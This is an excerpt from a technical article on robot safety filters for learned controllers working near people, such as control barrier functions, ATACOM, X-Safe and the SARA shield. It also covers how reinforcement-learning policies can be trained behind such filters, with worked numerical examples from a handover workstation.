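| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | up to 0.2 m/s forwards | retreat at 1.4 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | no advance | retreat at 1.6 m/s |

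The policy chooses a velocity in three dimensions, and the filter should change it as little as possible. If $u_\pi$ is now the policy's velocity command and $n$ a unit vector pointing from gripper to worker, the filter solves

$$
\min_{u}\; \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad n^{\top} u \le \alpha h - v_h .
$$

For a single condition, the filter needs no iterative solver. It subtracts the excess speed along $n$ and leaves the rest of the velocity unchanged. Suppose the worker is still, the spare distance is 0.25 metres, and the policy's action is to move at 0.8 metres per second towards the worker and 0.3 sideways. The filter reduces the 0.8 to 0.5 and keeps the 0.3.

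The condition also helps after a breach. If a measurement error has let the gripper come 5 centimetres too close, $h$ is −0.05 and the condition requires the gap to widen at 0.1 metres per second. A persistent error, however, can keep the gripper too close. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a disturbed system stays only within a relaxed version of the safe set. If the camera keeps underestimating the worker's speed by 0.2 metres per second, $h$ can settle at −0.2/2 = −0.1, which leaves the gripper 10 centimetres closer than the minimum distance. The designer can add those 10 centimetres to the minimum if the bound on the error is right.

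### A wall behind the gripper

The retreat in the table requires free space. Suppose a wall is 0.3 metres behind the gripper, and a second barrier function with the same rate constant keeps the arm from hitting it. The arm may then back away at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second, exactly the speed that the worker's approach requires. A tenth of a second later, the worker's approach requires a retreat at 0.78 metres per second, but the second barrier function allows only 0.46. No command satisfies both conditions, so the optimisation has no solution.

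Without the condition for the wall, the filter would drive the gripper into it at 1.1 metres per second after about a third of a second. Kim stresses that the safety claim no longer holds once the optimisation becomes infeasible, because the theorem doesn't cover a controller with no defined output. The software will still send the motors a command, perhaps the previous one, so the designer has to choose it beforehand.

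The limits are hard to enforce because the worker moves. Kim describes a moving obstacle as a drift that the robot cannot control. An arm bolted to a table cannot keep its distance from someone who walks towards it indefinitely, because it would have to keep retreating at walking speed.

Speed and separation monitoring is less strict, requiring only that the arm be at rest before the person reaches it. The arm can brake wherever it is, provided the filter starts the braking early enough. If the worker then walks into the motionless arm, this violates the condition on distance but not the standard. Zanella and colleagues describe safety under the standard as functional, meaning that the robot has to operate within limits that keep the risk acceptable. Stopping fits this description because the robot can do it without the worker's cooperation. It also avoids a hazard of retreating, which moves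 the elbow or gripper quickly into a space where someone else may be standing.

### Torque limits and sampled time

The speed limit above assumes that the controller can change the gripper's velocity instantly, but real motors produce torque, which changes velocity gradually. Kim therefore distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which only describes the safe states, from a valid one, for which some command within the motors' limits satisfies the rate condition at every state. Many published demonstrations do not check that their barrier function is valid. They present a theorem for general systems and then test it on a model that stands still when its command is zero, where simply forbidding the robot to enter the obstacle would also have prevented collisions.

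If the worker stays still, a gripper approaching exactly at the speed limit has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 1.0 metre per second and α = 2, that is 2.0 metres per second squared, and the workstation's arm can decelerate at up to 3.3. At α = 5 the required deceleration is 5.0, so the function is no longer valid at that speed. Lowering α reduces the deceleration required at a given speed but slows the arm. With 10 centimetres to spare, α = 2 permits only 0.2 metres per second, although the arm could brake from about 0.8 in that distance if it reacted at once.

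When the command is an acceleration $a$ towards the worker, it no longer appears in the first derivative of the distance. Ames and colleagues handle this case with a condition on the second derivative. For a still worker and a closing speed $v$ it reads

$$
a \le p_1 p_2\, h - (p_1 + p_2)\, v ,
$$

with positive constants $p_1$ and $p_2$. With both at 2 per second, a spare distance of 0.5 metres and a speed of 1.0, the filter requires braking at 2.0 metres per second squared, as before. The proof also restricts where the motion may begin. One requirement is that $p_1$ be at least the initial closing speed divided by the initial spare distance, so with these constants the filter cannot vouch for an arm that is already closing at 1.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres.

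Even a function that is valid for a still worker can fail when the worker moves suddenly. For example, the gripper is advancing at 1.0 metre per second with 0.5 metres to spare when the worker's hand starts moving towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The gripper must now retreat at 0.6 metres per second, but the arm needs almost half a second to reach that velocity. In that time, the gap would shrink by nearly 0.9 metres, which is more than the 0.5 metres to spare.

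Ames and colleagues give a way to construct a function that accounts for the motors' limits. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h$ as the smallest spare distance during it. If the worker is still, $h$ is the current spare distance minus the braking distance. At 1.0 metre per second the braking distance is 0.15 metres, so a spare distance of 0.5 metres gives an $h$ of 0.35 metres. Under mild conditions, the manoeuvre always satisfies the rate condition, so the optimisation always has a solution. For an arm with seven joints, however, the controller has to simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how the result changes with every joint angle and speed, which gets harder with more joints.

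Digital control adds another gap because the controller holds each command until the next update. If the worker is still, the robot uses up at most a fraction $\alpha T$ of the spare distance in an interval of $T$ seconds, so α = 2 is harmless even at ten updates per second. But a hand that starts moving at 1.6 metres per second just after a measurement covers 16 centimetres before the next update at that rate, or 1 centimetre at 167 updates per second. Assuming a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second at all times closes the gap, but forbids the robot from advancing at all within 0.8 metres.

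### When safety and stability conditions conflict

A stability condition may require a movement that violates a barrier function's constraint. Suppose the gripper's target is 0.2 metres ahead, in the direction of the approaching worker. A natural Lyapunov function is $V = \tfrac12 x^2$, where $x$ is the distance to the target. If the designer requires $V$ to fall at a rate of at least $2V$, the gripper has to advance at 0.2 metres per second or more, but the barrier function requires it to retreat at 0.6 metres per second.

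Ames and colleagues settle such conflicts by adding a variable δ that relaxes the stability condition only:

$$
\dot V \le -2V + \delta, \qquad \dot h \ge -\alpha h .
$$

The optimisation penalises δ heavily, so δ stays near zero as long as the two conditions are compatible. In the example, δ has to rise to 0.16, and $V$ grows while the gripper backs away. Reaching a point in mid-air late harms nobody, so safety should have priority here. However, relaxing the stability condition does not resolve a conflict between two safety conditions, such as those for the worker and the wall.

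Passivity is harder to give up because it protects the worker too. If the worker is already holding the part and pulls with 50 newtons, a gripper that retreats at 0.6 metres per second delivers 30 watts to the worker's arm. An energy tank with a flow limit of 0.5 watts would slow the retreat to 1 centimetre per second. The two filters then correct each other's output, and the one applied last determines the motion. Stopping the gripper cuts the power to zero, which satisfies the tank but not the condition on distance. It seems best to replace the condition on distance with the contact limits before the exchange begins.

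### Action spaces without unsafe actions

ATACOM, a method developed by researchers in Darmstadt and at Huawei, changes what the policy's actions mean, whereas a filter corrects actions after the policy has chosen them. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, explains the idea with a sphere. A point whose velocity is always tangent to the surface stays on the surface, so if every action represents a tangent direction, no action moves the point off the sphere.

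Most safety limits describe a region, not a surface, so ATACOM adds a variable for the unused margin. For a constraint $c(q) \le 0$ on the joint positions $q$, the original version sets

$$
c(q) + \tfrac12 \mu^2 = 0 .
$$

The pairs $(q, \mu)$ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. At each step, the controller computes the directions tangent to this surface, and the policy's output selects a combination of them. As the margin shrinks, $\mu$ approaches zero and the directions that lead towards the limit gradually vanish.

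That version covered only quantities the robot controls directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended it to people and moving obstacles, whose velocities the controller has to measure or estimate. They also replaced the square. Because μ and −μ describe the same margin, the same policy output could move the robot in opposite directions, and training failed. Their new function removes this ambiguity and hardly changes actions far from a limit. (Its printed formula needs a minus sign in place of a plus to have solutions on the safe side.)

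In one dimension, the method multiplies the policy's speed command $u_\pi$ by a fraction $s$ that depends on the spare distance $h$, and adds a retreat from the approaching person:

$$
u = s\,u_\pi - (1 - s)\,v_h, \qquad s = \frac{(e^{\beta h} - 1)^2}{1 + (e^{\beta h} - 1)^2} .
$$

When β is 10 per metre and the worker is still, a command towards the worker keeps almost all its speed at 0.5 metres, 75% at 10 centimetres and 1% at 1 centimetre. If the worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second while the policy commands 1.0 towards the worker, the corrected command is 0.34 metres per second forwards at 10 centimetres and 0.83 backwards at 5. The distance shrinks from 10 to 5 centimetres in about 0.04 seconds, and no arm of this class can reverse that fast. A smaller β spreads the change over a longer distance. At zero distance, the formula requires the gripper to retreat at the worker's full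 speed, so this method also fails if there is a wall behind the gripper.

According to Robohub's account, the method enforces the constraints at each step but not over a whole motion. The developers compare the danger to prey that avoids each predator in a group but still gets cornered. They add that violations cannot be exactly zero in a digital controller, but a higher control frequency makes them smaller, and a correction term pulls the robot back to the surface.

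Liu and colleagues tested the extended method on a TIAGo++ robot that carries a cup past a person at a table. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the arm to the person's body. In simulation, the person replayed recorded movements that took no account of a robot. The robot collided an average of 9.2 times (standard deviation 8.1) over 2 million training steps, so the constraint did not always hold, even in simulation.

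In 25 trials with a real person, who looked at a phone and reached for an object, the robot never touched the person. The smallest distance between them in each trial averaged 18.5 centimetres, and in 96% of the trials the robot did not spill the sugar that stood in for water. Twenty-five trials without a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate of 11% at 95% confidence. The trials also relied on a motion-capture system, and Liu and colleagues list near-perfect perception and an accurate tracking controller among the requirements.

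The more recent *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim by sampling. It draws about a thousand joint configurations around the arm's current one and tests each for collisions in a simulator. It then cuts away the colliding parts with flat planes and repeats until a statistical test accepts the remaining region. It keeps the direction of the policy's action but scales its length. If the largest allowed step in some direction is 0.015 radians and the safe region ends at 0.006, every action in that direction shrinks to 40% of its length. A step of 0.010 becomes 0.004, and a step of 0.005, which was already safe, becomes 0.002.

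In simulation, a Franka Panda had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. With the policy alone, the robot was in collision in 31.3% of time steps and completed the task in 73.3% of episodes. RAIL, an earlier safeguard based on reachable sets, reduced collisions to 0.8% of time steps but also lowered the success rate to 53.2%. X-Safe reduced collisions to 0.04% (0.02% according to the paper's text), with a success rate of 66.4%. It altered 54% of actions, compared with 23% for RAIL, because its scaling also slows actions that would have been safe.

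When no region passes the test in time, X-Safe steers the arm towards the middle of the best region found so far. In tests with boxes as obstacles, success fell from 66% to 44% when the arm simply stopped instead, because it got stuck beside them. X-Safe assumes that obstacles stay still between updates, and Beaudin and colleagues leave handling people to future work. Its formal guarantee is also too weak for people. The guarantee is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of an accepted region is in collision. At 60 uniformly chosen actions per second, that would allow about one collision every second. The measured rate was far lower, but it was measured only on those tasks.

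### A checked stop in reserve

Thumm and colleagues guarantee a safe action by never letting the arm move without a verified way to stop. Their filter, SARA shield, repeats the following steps in every control cycle, about 167 times per second on their robot:

1. Convert the policy's latest action into a goal for the arm and plan the next short piece of motion towards it, the intended trajectory.
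2. Append a failsafe trajectory that brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
3. Compute the space that each link of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy at any time until the arm has stopped.
4. Check the whole motion, intended piece and braking together, against the contact condition.
5. If it passes, carry out the intended piece. If it fails, carry out the failsafe trajectory from the last motion that passed.

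The contact condition has to hold for every link $i$, every body part $j$ and every time interval of the motion. With $T_i$ as the kinetic energy the link could bring to a contact, it is

$$
\text{no contact} \;\lor\; \big(\text{free} \land T_i < T^{\text{free}}_{ij}\big) \;\lor\; \big(\text{not free} \land T_i < T^{\text{clamp}}_{ij}\big) ,
$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The motion is safe if the two cannot touch, if they can touch but the body part can recoil and the energy is below the limit for free contact, or if clamping is possible and the energy is below the limit for clamped contact. One unsafe interval rejects the whole motion.

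The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some moment it has a verified failsafe trajectory. If the next motion passes the check, it comes with its own failsafe trajectory. If the motion fails, the arm follows the previous failsafe trajectory, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm had stopped. The arm therefore has a verified way to stop in every later cycle, so it still has a command to follow when an optimisation has no solution.

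#### How the shield detects possible clamping

The shield can apply the higher limit for free contact only if it can prove that clamping is impossible. A body part can be trapped between the robot's arm and a fixed surface such as the table, or between two links of the arm. The shield first checks whether the body part could reach the surface. If it could, the shield compares the narrowest gap between the link and the surface with the diameter of the body part. A gripper that stays 30 centimetres above the table cannot clamp a forearm 10 centimetres thick, but one that descends to 8 centimetres can.

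A link that is moving away from the surface cannot clamp anything either. The shield checks the whole link, not just its closest point, because a rotating link can move away at one end and towards the surface at the other. It computes a lower bound on the speed of every point of the link, accounting for the error that builds up between two time steps. When checking for clamping between links, it also ignores pairs that the robot's design keeps apart.

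If the worker's hands are stacked under the gripper, each may be thinner than the gap even when the two together are not. The shield therefore merges body parts that could touch each other into one, adds their diameters and applies the lowest of their energy limits.

#### What the proof assumes

The proof holds whichever direction the worker moves, but it depends on assumptions about the worker's behaviour, the sensors, the robot arm and the map of the workplace.

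| Assumption | What happens at the workstation if it fails |
|---|---|
| The error and delay in the measured position of the person stay within known bounds | The shield may rule out a contact that is possible and let the arm cross at full speed |
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | A hand that lunges for a falling part can reach the arm before it has slowed down |
| The person does not actively move into harmful contact | The impact can exceed the limit although the arm's own energy is below it |
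| The arm follows its planned motion within a known error, and its highest joint speeds, accelerations and jerks are known | The arm stops later or elsewhere than the check assumed |
| The map contains every fixed surface that could trap someone | A toolbox left on the table turns a free contact into a clamped one, under the wrong limit |
| Body parts are no thicker than those of 95% of people, unless someone informs the system | A thick forearm gets trapped in a gap that the shield considers too wide |
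| The links are rigid, and the shape of each contact surface is known | A burr on the part cuts at an energy that is safe only for a blunt surface |
| The energy limits are correct | The shield enforces a harmful limit perfectly |

The shield's assumptions about the person's speed and intentions may look contradictory. It allows for the person approaching at 1.6 metres per second when it checks whether contact is possible, but counts only the robot arm's speed when it calculates how hard the contact would be. Suppose the robot arm moves at 0.68 metres per second, which corresponds to the limit of 1.3 joules for blunt contact with the forearm. If the worker swings a forearm towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the relative speed is about 2.3 metres per second and the spring model gives a force of roughly 550 newtons, well above the 320 newtons that the standard allows for a brief impact.

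The 1.3-joule value is too high for a clamped forearm, so it also illustrates the last row of the table. A designer who adopts the shield should set the clamped branch to 0.32 joules. Thumm and colleagues also leave sustained pressing to a separate reaction after contact, so the shield needs to be paired with a mechanism that releases a trapped forearm.

#### Speed and collision tests

In the comparison on recorded tabletop work, the full shield reached 92.6% efficiency, while a version that treats every contact as clamped reached 82.3%. Clamping detection therefore accounts for about 10 of the 33 percentage points that the shield gained over stopping before every possible contact. This gain is puzzling for blunt grippers, because the listed limits for free and clamped blunt contact are the same. It may come from the rule for touching body parts, which would apply the lowest of their limits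 to every contact if the shield could not rule out clamping. On a real Schunk arm with a person working beside it, the shield reached 93.7% efficiency.

To test clamped contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a certified measuring device that imitated five body parts, using four tool shapes and five collisions per combination. None of the 100 measured forces exceeded its limit. They entered the position of each imitation body part by hand, so the tests checked the braking and the energy calculation but not the system's perception of people.

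For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum of adjustable mass, and the height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. This energy always stayed below the shield's limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. Conservation of energy implies that the pendulum received no more energy than the arm had. Thumm and colleagues infer the reverse, that the arm had no more than the pendulum received, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. If two equal masses collide without rebounding, the struck one receives a quarter of the energy, so a pendulum with 0.25 joules could have been hit by an arm with 1 joule. Thumm and colleagues note that the low readings at higher speeds may mean that the collisions were not elastic.

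### Choosing a filter for the handover

The three approaches differ most when the worker does something unexpected.

| | Control barrier function | Constraint-respecting action space | SARA shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The arm stays in the safe set for as long as a valid command exists | Each step respects the constraint, apart from small errors between updates | The arm can always stop, and meets energy limits in any contact before that |
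| Computing time | Very short for one condition; a small optimisation for several | Depends on the distance model; Liu and colleagues controlled their manipulators at 30 Hz | 0.41 ms on average |
| Caution | Set by α; slow near the worker | Set by β or by the sampled region; also slows safe actions | Full speed until contact becomes possible, then limited by energy |
| Corrections | Small if the worker moves slowly; a sudden approach demands a retreat | Gradual, but steep near the limit | Braking along the planned path |
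| Wall behind the arm | May leave no valid command | May trap the arm | The arm stops |

The shield's average computing time fits within the 6-millisecond control cycle with time to spare, but a guarantee depends on the worst-case computing time, which cannot be determined from the standard deviation of 0.29 milliseconds. If a calculation finishes late, the arm can at least continue along the last verified failsafe trajectory.

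Abrupt corrections matter when the arm carries a cup or the worker already has a hand on the part. The proof for barrier functions requires commands that change without jumps, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* gives conditions under which the optimisation produces them. Kim warns that implementations can lose this property when the solver switches from one binding constraint to another, for example from the elbow to the gripper. The shield either lets the arm advance or brakes it in each cycle, so near a limit it may alternate between the two, which the worker would feel as a tremor in the part. But the braking follows the planned path, so the gripper does not swerve towards something the policy had steered around.

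As described here, only the shield lets the arm complete the handover. A barrier function on distance always keeps the gripper away from the hand. The designer could instead define the barrier function as the energy limit minus the arm's kinetic energy. The rate condition would then restrict how fast the motors may add energy. With 0.1 joules left and α = 2, they could add it at no more than 0.2 watts. This would limit the energy the arm itself contributes to a contact, but it would also hold the arm to contact speeds when nobody is near, unless another part of the system determined when contact is possible.

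The workstation can use two of these methods in sequence. First, a barrier function or a scaled action space slows the gripper smoothly as it nears the worker, so the shield seldom has to brake. The shield comes last, and nothing after it may alter the command, because its proof covers only the motion it has checked. Even a smoothing filter added after the shield to reduce gear wear could delay braking by a few hundredths of a second and invalidate the verified stop.

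## Training a policy that will run under these limits

A safety filter changes some of the policy's actions before the arm carries them out. Learning algorithms improve a policy by comparing its actions with their results, and this comparison is less reliable when the result comes from an action the policy didn't choose. The designer can train the policy without the filter and add the filter later, train the policy with the filter running, or train the policy to anticipate the filter.

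### Adding the filter after training

Training without the filter is the simplest option, and in simulation it puts nobody at risk. Suppose the handover policy learns to approach the worker at 0.8 metres per second until just before the exchange. On the real arm, the barrier function from the previous section permits only 0.5 metres per second when 0.25 metres of margin remains, and less as the margin shrinks. The policy keeps commanding 0.8, so the filter reduces every command. If the arm uses SARA shield instead, it brakes to a stop partway across the table. Training included no such stops, so the policy may keep repeating the same command while the arm starts and stops in front of the worker.

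How much this matters depends on the task. In the maze experiment, the policy trained without energy limits still found the exit in simulation once the filter was on. But unlike a fixed wall, a worker's hand can trigger the filter at a different place in each handover. Longer training doesn't remove the need for a filter. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to stabilise a simulated drone (*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), and the unfiltered policies still broke the safety limits after training had converged.

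### Storing the proposed or the executed action

With the filter running during training, each step has a proposed action $a$ and an executed action $a_{\text{safe}}$. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. In a simple form, the update after each step is

$$
Q(s,\hat a) \leftarrow Q(s,\hat a) + \eta\,\big(\hat r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,\hat a)\big),
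$$

where η is the learning rate, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the policy's action there. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to choose the stored action $\hat a$ and the stored reward $\hat r$. The penalty in the table, with a weight $w$, is a common choice.

| What the algorithm stores | $\hat a$ | $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $a$ | $r$ |
| Proposed action with a penalty for intervention | $a$ | $r - w\lVert a - a_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$ |
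| Executed action | $a_{\text{safe}}$ | $r$ |
| Both, if the proposal was unsafe | one record with $a$, one with $a_{\text{safe}}$ | with the penalty for $a$, without it for $a_{\text{safe}}$ |

Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 1.2 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.5, and the worker takes the part without a bump. If the algorithm stores the proposed speed with that outcome, it trains the policy as if moving at 1.2 metres per second had produced the gentle handover. This does no harm while the same filter is running, but if someone later loosens the filter, the arm will move faster than it ever did in training.

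An algorithm that stores the executed action correctly records what the arm did, but it collects no data on 1.2 metres per second in that state. If the critic overestimates the value of that speed, nothing corrects the estimate and the policy keeps proposing it. Storing the executed action also suits off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from any recorded action. It suits PPO less well because PPO is on-policy and learns from actions chosen by its current policy, whereas the executed action came from the filter.

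The policy also needs to observe whatever triggers the filter. If it receives only the positions of the worker's hands but the filter also reacts to the face, the same proposed action will sometimes succeed and sometimes end in a stop, and the learning algorithm will treat the difference as random.

In the drone tests by Krasowski and colleagues, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter replaced unsafe actions with a random safe action or the nearest safe one. Storing the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but reduced the reward when it chose a random one. Neither these tests nor the group's other task, balancing a pendulum, involved people.

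### Why the policy keeps proposing blocked motions

With 0.25 metres to spare, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second to 0.5, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It is a problem for algorithms that adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, because an accurate estimate is the same for every proposal above 0.5. If 0.4 metres per second would be best, the estimate doesn't show that a policy proposing 0.8 should slow down. In one of the paper's examples, the policy's proposals were still outside the safe set after 50 updates, although the best action was safe.

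The designer can instead build the filter into the policy and let the algorithm differentiate through it. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, but aliasing now affects the filter's derivative. Raising the proposal from 0.8 to 0.9 doesn't change the filter's output, so the derivative in that direction is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies this approach matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

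*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter still converges to the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. The proof applies to algorithms that converge, and the flat signal caused by aliasing can keep a practical algorithm from reaching that policy. The proof also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, but a worker's behaviour changes as they get used to the arm.

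### Training the policy to anticipate the filter

A penalty for proposing speeds above the filter's limit restores the missing signal. With a weight of 1, proposing 0.8 metres per second when the filter allows 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.09 points per action, and proposing 1.2 reduces it by 0.49. The policy therefore learns to lower its proposals, but only to 0.5, where the penalty ends. It then drives at the limit and relies on the filter for its entire safety margin. If the camera underestimates the worker's speed, the policy adds no margin to compensate. One remedy would be to start the penalty at a lower speed, for example at 80% of the permitted speed.

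The penalty weight is hard to choose. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tested a fixed penalty for each intervention in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed far worse at the task. An arm at the workstation trained with too large a penalty might never leave the tray.

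They therefore change the action before the shield has to brake. Each policy action lasts many control cycles, but the shield normally checks only the next cycle and the braking motion after it. Their method checks the whole action in advance. If the action fails, the system either tries random actions until one passes or shortens the motion to the longest collision-free straight path. If neither works, the arm stays still. The shield keeps running too, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on this check.

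The test used a simulated six-joint arm reaching for targets near a person whose movements came from recordings. With the shield alone, the trained policy triggered a failsafe stop in 2.5% of its actions. Checking actions in advance reduced this to about 0.25%, with little or no loss in performance. If the workstation's policy chose five actions per second and each handover took five seconds, there would be about six stops in every hundred handovers with the advance check, compared with about six in every ten with the shield alone. A Lagrangian method with a budget for interventions failed to learn a useful policy for the same task, even after extensive tuning.

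### Human-Robot Gym

Such methods were hard to compare on shared tasks until *Human-Robot Gym* provided a common set of simulated people and a common shield. Thumm and colleagues describe it as the first benchmark suite with a shield that provably guarantees human safety. It defines eight tasks and supports seven robot arms, including the Panda. The experiments covered six of the tasks on a Schunk arm, with the shield running during training.

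| Task | Recorded human motions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 12 | Solved |
| Picking and placing | 12 | Solved, with nearly 100% success for the best method |
| Lifting together | 9 | Partly solved |
| Robot hands an object to the person | 15 | Partly solved |
| Person hands an object to the robot | 11 | Not solved |
| Stacking together | 8 | Not solved |

The simulated person replays movements captured from people doing the same task. A recording cannot know how long the robot will take, so each one has a marked waiting phase. If the robot has not done its part when this phase begins at time $t_I$, the simulator replaces the playback time with

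$$
t_A = t_I + \sum_{i} v_i \sin\big(\omega_i (t - t_I)\big),
$$

where the amplitudes $v_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ vary at random between episodes. The recording then plays forwards and backwards around the waiting point, so the person sways slightly instead of freezing. Once the robot delivers the object, the recording continues.

The baseline algorithm was SAC. In tasks that rewarded only success, two changes helped: starting episodes from states that a hand-written controller had reached, and giving extra reward for acting like that controller. The extra reward requires a controller that the algorithm can consult at every step, which many tasks lack.

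Thumm and colleagues checked whether policies merely memorised the recordings by training on seven of the nine lifting motions and testing on the other two, with five different splits. Rewards and success rates were only slightly lower on the unseen motions. This suggests that a few recordings can be enough to train for similar movements, but the experiment doesn't test how a person would respond to the robot. They also report no results without the shield, so it's unclear how many failures in the handover tasks are due to the slow final approach the shield imposes.

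Later work changed the shield, and the energy limits in the 2024 version should make handovers faster. ContactRL and SAGE are each tested on their own simulated tasks, so their success rates can't be compared with those in the table.

### SAGE

In *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), robots and a person carry a large object together. Each robot's policy is a decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no tests on the robot's observations leads to a simple formula for its next step. An engineer can read the tree to see why the robot proposed a motion. A single filter based on control barrier functions then corrects all the robots' proposals together.

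Two mismatches can arise in training. The first is between the action a robot proposes and the action it executes after the filter changes it. Near an active limit, the filter's derivative removes the signal that would teach the robot to stop proposing unsafe motions. The second is between each robot's own update and the update that would suit the team. Suppose two robots and a worker carry a tabletop. If one robot proposes to move towards the worker, the filter may slow both robots, which lowers the other robot's reward even though its own proposal was fine.

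#### A softer filter for training

For the mismatch between proposal and execution, Li and colleagues use an approximate filter during training, called SAIL. In one dimension, with a speed limit $u_{\max}$ and a proposal $a$, it computes

$$
\bar a = \arg\min_{u}\; \tfrac12 (u - a)^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2} \max(u - u_{\max},\, 0)^2 .
$$

With a limit of 0.5 metres per second and κ = 9, the approximate filter returns 0.53 for a proposed speed of 0.8 and 0.54 for 0.9, whereas the exact filter would return 0.5 in both cases. The approximation therefore passes a fraction $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the gradient back to the policy, here a tenth. κ increases during training, which gradually brings the approximation closer to the exact filter.

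The algorithm then adds random variation around 0.53, and the exact filter corrects the varied action before the robot moves. Some varied actions fall below 0.5, where the reward depends on the speed, and the surviving signal lets the policy learn from them. After training, the designers remove SAIL and keep the exact filter.

#### What the Lyapunov condition covers

For the mismatch between the robots, Li and colleagues compute two directions for changing the policies' parameters: $g_{\text{ind}}$, which combines each robot's own update, and $g_{\text{team}}$, which treats the team as a whole. The gap between them is

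$$
W = \tfrac12 \lVert g_{\text{ind}} - g_{\text{team}} \rVert^2 .
$$

Their method, TALO, looks for an update $g$ that reduces this gap at a minimum rate σ:

$$
\nabla W^{\top} g \le -\sigma W .
$$

If $g_{\text{ind}}$ doesn't meet the condition, TALO subtracts just enough of $\nabla W$ from it, apart from a small term for numerical stability:

$$
g = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{\max\big(\nabla W^{\top} g_{\text{ind}} + \sigma W,\; 0\big)}{\lVert \nabla W \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\, \nabla W .
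$$

This has the form of a Lyapunov condition, but it applies to the learning updates, not the physical motion. $W$ depends on the policies' parameters and contains no position, velocity or force, so a small $W$ doesn't show that the tabletop will stop swinging or that the worker can hold it steady. Even for learning, the condition is local. Li and colleagues state that it doesn't imply convergence and that the team update is a reference, not a known best direction.

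#### Simulation results

They tested five combinations in nine simulated scenarios, in which three carriers moved an object through gates, corridors and a maze. HAPPO is a standard algorithm for training several robots together.

| Method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads | Proposals that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | – |
| HAPPO with filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
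| With filter and TALO | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| With filter and SAIL | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| SAGE (filter, SAIL and TALO) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

The filter prevented nearly all collisions but more than doubled the number of dropped loads. A dropped load can also injure a person, and the barrier functions evidently did not prevent drops. SAGE eliminated most of this increase, though it still dropped more loads than the unfiltered robots. Its success rate was higher than that of the version with SAIL alone, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. In the U-shaped corridor, TALO alone succeeded more often, at 74.3% compared with 62.3%.

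About one in seven of SAGE's proposals still broke a limit, so the robots still needed the filter. Li and colleagues report that SAIL reduced the size of the filter's corrections by 85%, but under deployment conditions they shrank from 0.21 to 0.13, or by 38%. Some collisions remained because the filter relies on a prediction one step ahead, which can be wrong.

#### Trials with two humanoids and a person

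In the physical trials, two Unitree G1 humanoids and a person carried a board, with four trials in each of two formations. The trips took about two minutes, the board's tilt stayed below 2.2 degrees 95% of the time, and the smallest clearance to an obstacle was 9.1 centimetres. Other trials used different loads, including an octagonal table. Li and colleagues present the trials as evidence of feasibility. They do not report the forces on the person or any comparison with a simpler method.

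The filter treats the person's measured action as fixed and adjusts only the robots' actions. If the person stumbles or lets go, the filter can respond only after measuring the change. In simulation, all three carriers were learned policies, so the robots had trained with partners that learned alongside them. Gu and colleagues report that policies trained this way tend not to work very well with people. One proposed improvement is to train with many different partners, including earlier and less skilled versions of each, but its developers had tested it only in a virtual game.

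### People who react to the robot

Recorded people have a different limitation, which is that they don't react to the robot. If the simulated arm rushes at the worker, the recorded hand keeps reaching for the part. A real worker might pull back and delay the handover, or tense up, which can make a compliant arm oscillate. The policy cannot learn these effects of rushing from recordings. It may also learn to depend on the timing of the recorded reach, but real workers soon learn when the arm usually arrives and start reaching earlier.

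Feedback from people has a similar weakness. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that it depends on the robot's current policy, so stop signals collected with a slow arm may not show when the same workers would stop a faster one. Training with people is also expensive. Gu and colleagues suggest mixed reality as a partial substitute, with a real person facing a virtual arm that cannot hit them. But the headsets are inconvenient and can cause motion sickness and fatigue. A virtual arm also cannot pull on the worker's hand, so it provides little information about the moment when the worker and the robot both hold the part.

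A reasonable division of the work at the workstation would be as follows, with the filter active whenever a person is within reach.

| What the designer needs | From simulation | With people present |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that grasps and carries the part | Most of the training | A check on the real arm |
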